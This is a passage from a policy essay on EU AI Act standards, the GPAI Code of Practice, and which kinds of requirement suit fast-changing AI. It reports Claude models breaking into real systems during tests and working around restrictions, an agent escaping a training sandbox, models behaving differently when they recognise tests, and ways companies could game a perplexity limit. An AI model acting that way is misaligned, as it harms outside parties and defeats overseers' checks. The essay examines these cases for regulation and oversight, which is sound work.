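Critics objected that these measures weaken consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that drafts would still go through a public enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about exclusion but a less convincing one on technical quality. If a hospital points out during the enquiry that a draft test misses a kind of error, the committee can publish the draft unchanged and correct the test in a later edition. Until then, companies could follow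 the incomplete version and, once the Commission had cited it, benefit from the presumption of conformity.

Skipping the final vote could also make drafts harder to approve. A country that likes a draft but wants one clause corrected would normally vote yes and expect the committee to respond before the final vote. Without that vote, its safest choice may be to vote no.

The small drafting group is easier to defend, because most committees rely on a few people to write the text and the working groups still saw the result. But "final comments" from a working group near a deadline are unlikely to change a draft's structure.

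### What CEN and CENELEC have delivered

The first standard written in support of the Act is EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*). The Commission cited it in the Official Journal that October, and it took legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*), almost 41 months after the Commission's first request.

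EN 18286 covers how a company controls, documents and maintains its AI systems over their life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system. The first standard the committee finished is therefore a process standard, like ISO/IEC 42001. EN 18286 does not specify how accurate or robust a product has to be, because those subjects belong to standards that do not yet exist.

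Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, requirements should preferably address a product's design and properties rather than a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 could hardly avoid setting requirements for companies, because Article 17 regulates them, but this preference will apply more directly to the remaining standards.

In October 2026 the other requested standards were still in development. At least one of the most important, the risk management standard prEN 18228, now looks set to miss the Q4 target. Its draft is dated May 2026, and Germany's public consultation on it ran until 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards body DIN. That left seven weeks to collect the comments, approve the text and publish it before the end of the year.

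### The Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them in a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than a set date for each group of systems. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that legislators kept the delay but replaced the link to readiness with fixed dates.

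| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have begun.

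Fixed dates let companies plan. They also remove an incentive to stall. Under the Commission's proposal, a company with experts on JTC 21 could have postponed its own legal duties by slowing the committee down. But the duties will now begin whether or not the standards exist.

The quality management standard took legal effect a little under a year after its enquiry began in the autumn of 2025. If the risk management standard takes as long, the Commission will cite it between about April and September 2027, depending on whether the period is counted from the draft's date or the German consultation. Companies would then have roughly three to seven months to apply it before December.

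*European AI Standards* (Kilian et al., 2025) reports interviews about the Act with people at 23 organisations. At the time, companies expected the standards in early 2026 and the duties that August, a gap of six to eight months, but the study found that they would need about a year. It also found that smaller firms struggled to take part in the committees. The sample is small, and companies that want a later deadline have a reason to overstate how long they need. But the estimate is plausible, since a company may have to change how it collects data and tests products as well as its paperwork. The interviews took place before any of the standards existed, so they show what companies expected, not how the standards work in practice.

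### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the European bodies writing AI standards were heavily skewed towards the technology industry. In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants declare their clients.

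The Commission's reply of February 2026 shows that outsiders can check little. The Commission held no official statistics on the interests represented in JTC 21. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what without consent. A questionnaire from a JTC 21 task group, begun in March 2025, found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This does not refute the complaint, because an "independent" could be a consultant with industry clients and a headcount doesn't show who writes the text.

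Some of the Commission's evidence is stronger. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group for the risk management and quality management standards. The EU also funds consumer, environmental and trade union organisations to take part in standards work, including an average of €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC. The Commission argued that industry belongs at the centre of the process because it has the technical knowledge and will use the standards.

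The legal dispute is about when a standard becomes law. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission read this as covering only standards it has already cited, and said that releasing drafts and minutes would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In a letter published with the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, objected that the court had not decided whether the public should see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

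On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply, but a change in the law could. The Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the EU's 2012 law on standardisation (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

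Minutes would matter for safety as well as fairness. If an expert warned of a failure that the final standard omits, the minutes might be the only record of the warning.

### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models themselves by October 2026. It relies on the Code of Practice, which the Act provides for.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, started the drafting process on 30 September 2024. It appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The chairs published three drafts for comment and held separate workshops with the companies that develop the models. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's target date of 2 May. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed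 it on 1 August.

| | European harmonised standard | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Experts from national standards bodies | Independent experts appointed by the AI Office |
| Who approves it | National bodies vote, then the Commission decides whether to cite it | The Commission and the AI Board assess whether it is adequate |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity once cited | A way to show compliance, without the presumption |
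| Revision | The committee revises it and national bodies vote | The AI Office encourages and facilitates updates, with no national vote |

The text was finished quickly largely because the chairs had to listen to objections but did not need two-thirds of any group to agree. A company that opposed a clause could not hold up the text, but it could decline to sign. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026.

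The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk (large-scale harm across society). Before releasing such a model, a developer must identify the risks, evaluate the model, define levels of risk, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also report serious incidents. Much of this resembles a safety case, and the developer again decides how much risk is acceptable, though the AI Office can challenge the decision.

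Some of the requirements cover who does what inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one commitment, under which a developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It also gives developers a detailed checklist and compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries. The regulator is therefore helping to interpret a text that independent experts wrote, whereas a standards committee normally interprets its own standards.

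The Code also leaves part of the revision to the companies. Each developer of a model with systemic risk must keep a written safety framework and review it at least once a year, so the framework's tests and risk levels can change without a change to the Code. This is faster than revision by committee, but it relies on the developer to notice new kinds of failure and report them to the AI Office.

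A harmonised standard could later give model developers the presumption of conformity that the Code can't. If the Commission requested one in January 2027 and the work took as long as the first AI Act standard did, the standard would take legal effect in mid-2030.

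## Which kinds of requirement suit fast-changing AI

A harmonised standard that took effect in 2030 would apply to models that did not exist when its committee began work. This mismatch is the basis of a general argument against consensus standards for AI:

1. AI capabilities change substantially within months.
2. Consensus standards take years to write.
3. A specific requirement becomes obsolete when the technology changes.
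4. A requirement general enough to stay current is too vague to constrain anyone.
5. So consensus standards for AI will be either obsolete or empty.

### How far the speed argument holds

There is strong evidence that AI capabilities change within months. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. The length of task that AI agents can complete without human help doubles about every four months, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a slower rate for coding, where the tasks that agents complete reliably grew at least threefold in a year, from under ten minutes of a programmer's time to about half an hour.

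| Period | Months | Growth in task length, doubling every four months | Growth in task length, tripling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting of the EU's Code of Practice | 9 | 5 times | 2 times |
| Average gap between editions of UL 9540A | 20 | 32 times | 6 times |
| ISO and IEC's limit for reaching the approval stage | 36 | 512 times | 27 times |
| First AI Act standard, from request to legal effect | 41 | About 1,200 times | About 42 times |
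| Longest life of a Publicly Available Specification | 72 | About 260,000 times | 729 times |

These are extrapolations, and a model that can work for longer is not always more dangerous. But even at the slower rate, a committee that takes three years to write a standard would have to write rules for agents that can handle tasks 27 times as long as any it could test at the start.

Full standards usually take years, though interim documents can be finished sooner. Developers could also slow the technology down. Several proposals from late 2026 would make companies wait at agreed points until safety methods catch up.

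Specific tests become obsolete quickly. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge published in 2020. According to the online newsletter Understanding AI, the best model at the time scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. Honest scores cannot rise much above 93 per cent because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. A standard that defined an advanced model as one scoring above 80 per cent would have covered no model in 2020 and every leading model a few years later.

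Defenders of standards can reply that goals and duties age more slowly than tests. A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outside computer system within three days is specific, and it applies however capable the model is. The same is true of duties to record an agent's actions or to name a person who can shut it down. Definitions can also last. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) lists obsolescence among the main obstacles to common AI rules, but one of its lessons from nanotechnology, telecommunications and other fields is to settle definitions and measurements early.

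This reply works well for rules about what a company does, but less well for rules about how a model behaves, because somebody has to test whether the model complies. The 787's special conditions correctly forbade uncontrolled heating of the battery, but Boeing and the FAA relied on a poor test for it. A duty to keep a model's risk acceptable has the same weakness, and its test goes out of date sooner than the duty itself.

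Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Some kinds of requirement make this choice easier because they depend less on knowing how a model will fail.

### Fixing the design or the use

A committee can require a specific design when an existing version has a long, good service record and inspectors can tell whether a new product matches it. Neither condition holds for general-purpose models. Developers replace them too quickly for a long record to build up, and nobody knows which features of a model's weights kept an earlier version safe.

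Limits on use are more promising. For example, a standard could let an AI customer service agent look up orders and issue refunds of up to £50, but require a person to approve anything larger. The committee can set this limit without knowing why the agent might issue a wrong refund. Because the agent might not follow an instruction, ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the limit.

Permission rules for AI agents ranked third in importance in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. The aviation committee set a similar limit when it excluded learned components from the most critical functions. That limit is easier to maintain because an aircraft part has one function, whereas customers will want a useful agent to have access to more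 and more of their systems.

### Fixing a result: the perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit based on a measurement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

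The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity is e raised to this power. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

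Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that this measure has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A limit on it would also restrict capabilities that testers have not thought to examine, if those capabilities improve along with prediction. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted Pachocki's view in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors OpenAI's figures.

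Those figures also show how hard it is to choose a limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5, leaving out an internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If companies had set a limit in February 2026 that models would take three years to reach at the old rate, models would have reached it in about five months at the new rate.

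Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity alone is a poor basis for a limit, because it leaves out much of what makes models capable, companies can easily game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

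Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. As an example of how much this later stage can add, Lorica cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) but capability scores of 127 and 149. Any perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3. Pachocki had acknowledged this gap and proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, so the objection applies more to perplexity alone than to the full proposal.

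Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, explained how a company could game the measure. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it would give a probability of zero to any token containing that letter. A company could do this less obviously by making its model give one common symbol a probability of one in a trillion. If that symbol made up one in every 180 tokens of the test text, log-perplexity would rise by about 0.15, enough to hide roughly a year of progress at OpenAI's recent rate, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

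Larsen and colleagues therefore want technical auditors to read the training code and data. They also warn that companies would keep finding better training methods while a limit held, and could advance very quickly once it loosened. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and auditors would probably notice blatant cheating. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said who would check compliance, what would happen to a company that broke the rules, or where the first limit should be.

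A safety test works as a standard only if a good result predicts how a model will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so they may behave differently when they recognise a test. A perplexity limit partly avoids this problem because perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how it behaves. For the same reason, the limit cannot show whether a model that meets it is safe.

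### Assuming failure: models that reached real systems

An assumed-failure requirement for AI would require the developer to assume that a model will attempt something harmful and to limit what it can reach. This works if engineers can build a barrier around the model, check it independently, and estimate the worst that could get through. In 2026 several companies discovered gaps in their barriers.

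Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

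The models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products, as is normal for such tests. This resembles burning a battery enclosure with its fire suppression switched off. Both are sensible ways to find out how bad a failure can be, but they rely on the surroundings to contain it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security as well as the models' own reasoning and willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

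A standard could address the security failure before anyone explains the reasoning. It could require testers to try to reach the internet from inside each test environment before a run begins, to block outside traffic unless a named person has approved it, and to make sure someone can stop the run at once. Such rules would become more necessary as models became more capable, although the barriers would have to get stronger. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

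Detection also took time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found the fourth, from January, in a set the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage. This search found no other case as serious. But Claude was mostly reviewing Claude's work, so the reviewer may have shared some of the weaknesses it was looking for.

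Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This ban on a use protected outsiders whatever had caused the behaviour, but it also means testers learn less about how models act online, where many customers use them.

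A ban on internet access also doesn't suit work that requires the internet. When the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Agents for everyday use usually need internet access too, so their developers need limits on what an agent may do once connected and a way to undo any damage.

### Requiring a process or an argument

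A process requirement works if the required practice makes the product safer and the evidence for this still applies after the next round of training. For general-purpose models, neither condition is well established. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

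METR found Anthropic's process to be the weaker part of the evidence. A standard requiring every developer to copy Anthropic's training and monitoring would provide much less assurance than the low risk estimate implies.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report gives more support to requirements that developers make an argument. The report is similar to a safety case, and outsiders could find its weak points because it set out its claims and evidence. METR called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so a reviewer who saw only that version would have had less reason for doubt.

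A safety argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities weakens as those capabilities grow. It also needs evidence of what the model cannot do. According to the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, companies partly justify releasing models by pointing to upper bounds on their risk, but fewer and fewer benchmarks are hard enough to provide them. A committee could require each safety case to state the capabilities at which its argument stops working. The developer would then have to write a new case before training or releasing a model that might exceed them.

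Safety cases can keep up with changes in AI because each developer writes a new one for each model, without waiting for a committee. But they are easy to write badly. Larsen and colleagues consider a perplexity limit harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because a number is more concrete.

### Where the comparison with batteries and aircraft fails

A grid battery stores electricity in one place, and engineers can find out what happens when it burns. A general-purpose AI model does different work for each customer, so no single test represents its use. NFPA's spacing rules keep a fire from spreading between battery enclosures, but companies that use identical copies of a model share its defects however far apart they are. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one defect could affect many industries on the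 same day.

Developers also retrain models far more often than manufacturers redesign aircraft. DO-178C relies on engineers assessing each change to a program by tracing which parts it affects. Nobody can do this reliably for a retrained model, so a small update may undo a behaviour that earlier tests confirmed.

The greatest difference is that AI models can act on their surroundings. A battery fire spreads according to fuel, air and distance, whereas Claude models found ways around restrictions to finish their tasks. A barrier that holds against a hundred random faults may therefore fail against a model that tries a hundred routes and uses the one that works. Computer security is a better guide here than fire safety because its engineers expect an intelligent opponent. Gekker and colleagues' priorities include studying how an AI system might attack the infrastructure that runs it.

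AI failures are in some ways easier to investigate, test for and stop than battery failures. A battery fire often destroys the evidence of its cause, whereas Anthropic could search millions of transcripts months after the event. Running the same model a thousand times costs testers much less than burning a thousand enclosures. A company that hosts its own model can also withdraw it from every customer at once, which no battery maker can do.

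### Stable duties with separate tests

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that laws define acceptable AI behaviour and that technical standards with numbered versions specify how to show compliance. They point to the EU's data protection law, which many organisations implement with the help of ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. They concede that the comparison is limited, because ISO 27001 covers a company's processes, while AI rules must also cover what a model does.

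Aviation offers better evidence. Because the FAA keeps the general aim in its regulations, it could adopt DO-311A by order within months of its release, without reconsidering that aim.

The main drawback is that if a law requires "acceptable" risk, whoever revises the test decides how much risk the public bears, and few legislators will read the revision. Wasi and colleagues themselves warn that large companies can capture standards by tying them to their own tools or by adding costs that small firms cannot afford. Their proposed label would report bias, energy use and the sources of training data, so a model that broke into outside systems could still get a good label.

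### Documents that expire

An interim document on AI could expire after perhaps 12 months, rather than the six years of a Publicly Available Specification. An expiry date ensures that somebody reviews the text and makes it harder for a provisional limit to become permanent through neglect.

Time limits on requirements have a mixed record. ASME dropped the three-year limit on its boiler code cases, and ISO's road vehicle committee has proposed to follow one provisional document on AI with two more. Companies that dislike a rule can also wait for it to expire. It would be safer to keep the old rule in force until a replacement is ready and require the committee to publish evidence that the old rule still works.

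### Revision after incidents

Trout and colleagues recommend updating standards in response to trends in AI incidents. They propose mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Participants in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked improved sharing of information and incidents second in importance.

The 787 fires led to a better battery test, but the FAA needed more than five years to adopt it. Anthropic's disclosures led it to change its own testing rules within weeks. Speed matters for AI because a model may be out of service within a year.

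The objection is that the rule improves only after people have been harmed or nearly harmed, which is too late for a failure that could cause a catastrophe. Companies also control most of the evidence. Incidents like those Anthropic disclosed leave few traces that outsiders would recognise, and a company that looks less carefully will report fewer of them. A disclosure rule therefore also needs to require companies to look for incidents.

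### Standards from industry and insurers

Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, which later became UL, in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. Trout and colleagues want similar bodies to write and maintain prescriptive standards for AI agents, and accredited auditors to check compliance. Insurers could then require compliance for cover or offer lower premiums for it. UL later issued four editions of its battery fire test in two years, which suggests that a private body can revise a test quickly when it wants to.

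Insurers have a reason to care about losses only when they have to pay for them. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude some losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from a failure at a model provider, and expect that purpose-built institutions and governments would have to cover the largest disasters. Insurers' standards would therefore have the least influence over the most serious failures.

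The people who propose such standards also tend to have something to gain. Trout works for an AI insurance company, and the co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and insurers. Gekker and two colleagues work for a company that sells security testing, and they disclosed that several of their recommendations could expand its market. RAND told independent reviewers about this conflict and asked them to check for bias. The EU's AI standards committee has a weaker safeguard, since its online platform does not show who employs its experts.

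An insurer and its customer can also agree on a standard without consulting anyone else the AI might harm, whereas a consensus committee has to hear objections from consumers and other affected groups, even if it overrules them. Trout and colleagues also want governments to recognise effective private standards in guidance and purchasing rules, which would give these agreements official backing.

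### Assessors inside the companies

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to employees' and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training.

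Assessors who see a model during development can change their tests as it changes, without waiting for a new edition of a standard. There is some evidence that outside review reveals failures. Anthropic found its fourth security incident while gathering transcripts to send to METR, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came partly from nonpublic examples.

Under the current arrangements, the companies choose the assessors and set the terms of access, so an assessor who publishes a damaging report risks losing the next invitation. A law like the one Amodei proposes could remove that risk, but it would not solve the shortage of assessors. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect two of the leading developers at once, much as one nail test misled Boeing, Thales and the FAA. Publishing the methods would let others check them for mistakes,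 but it would also show developers what the assessors look for.
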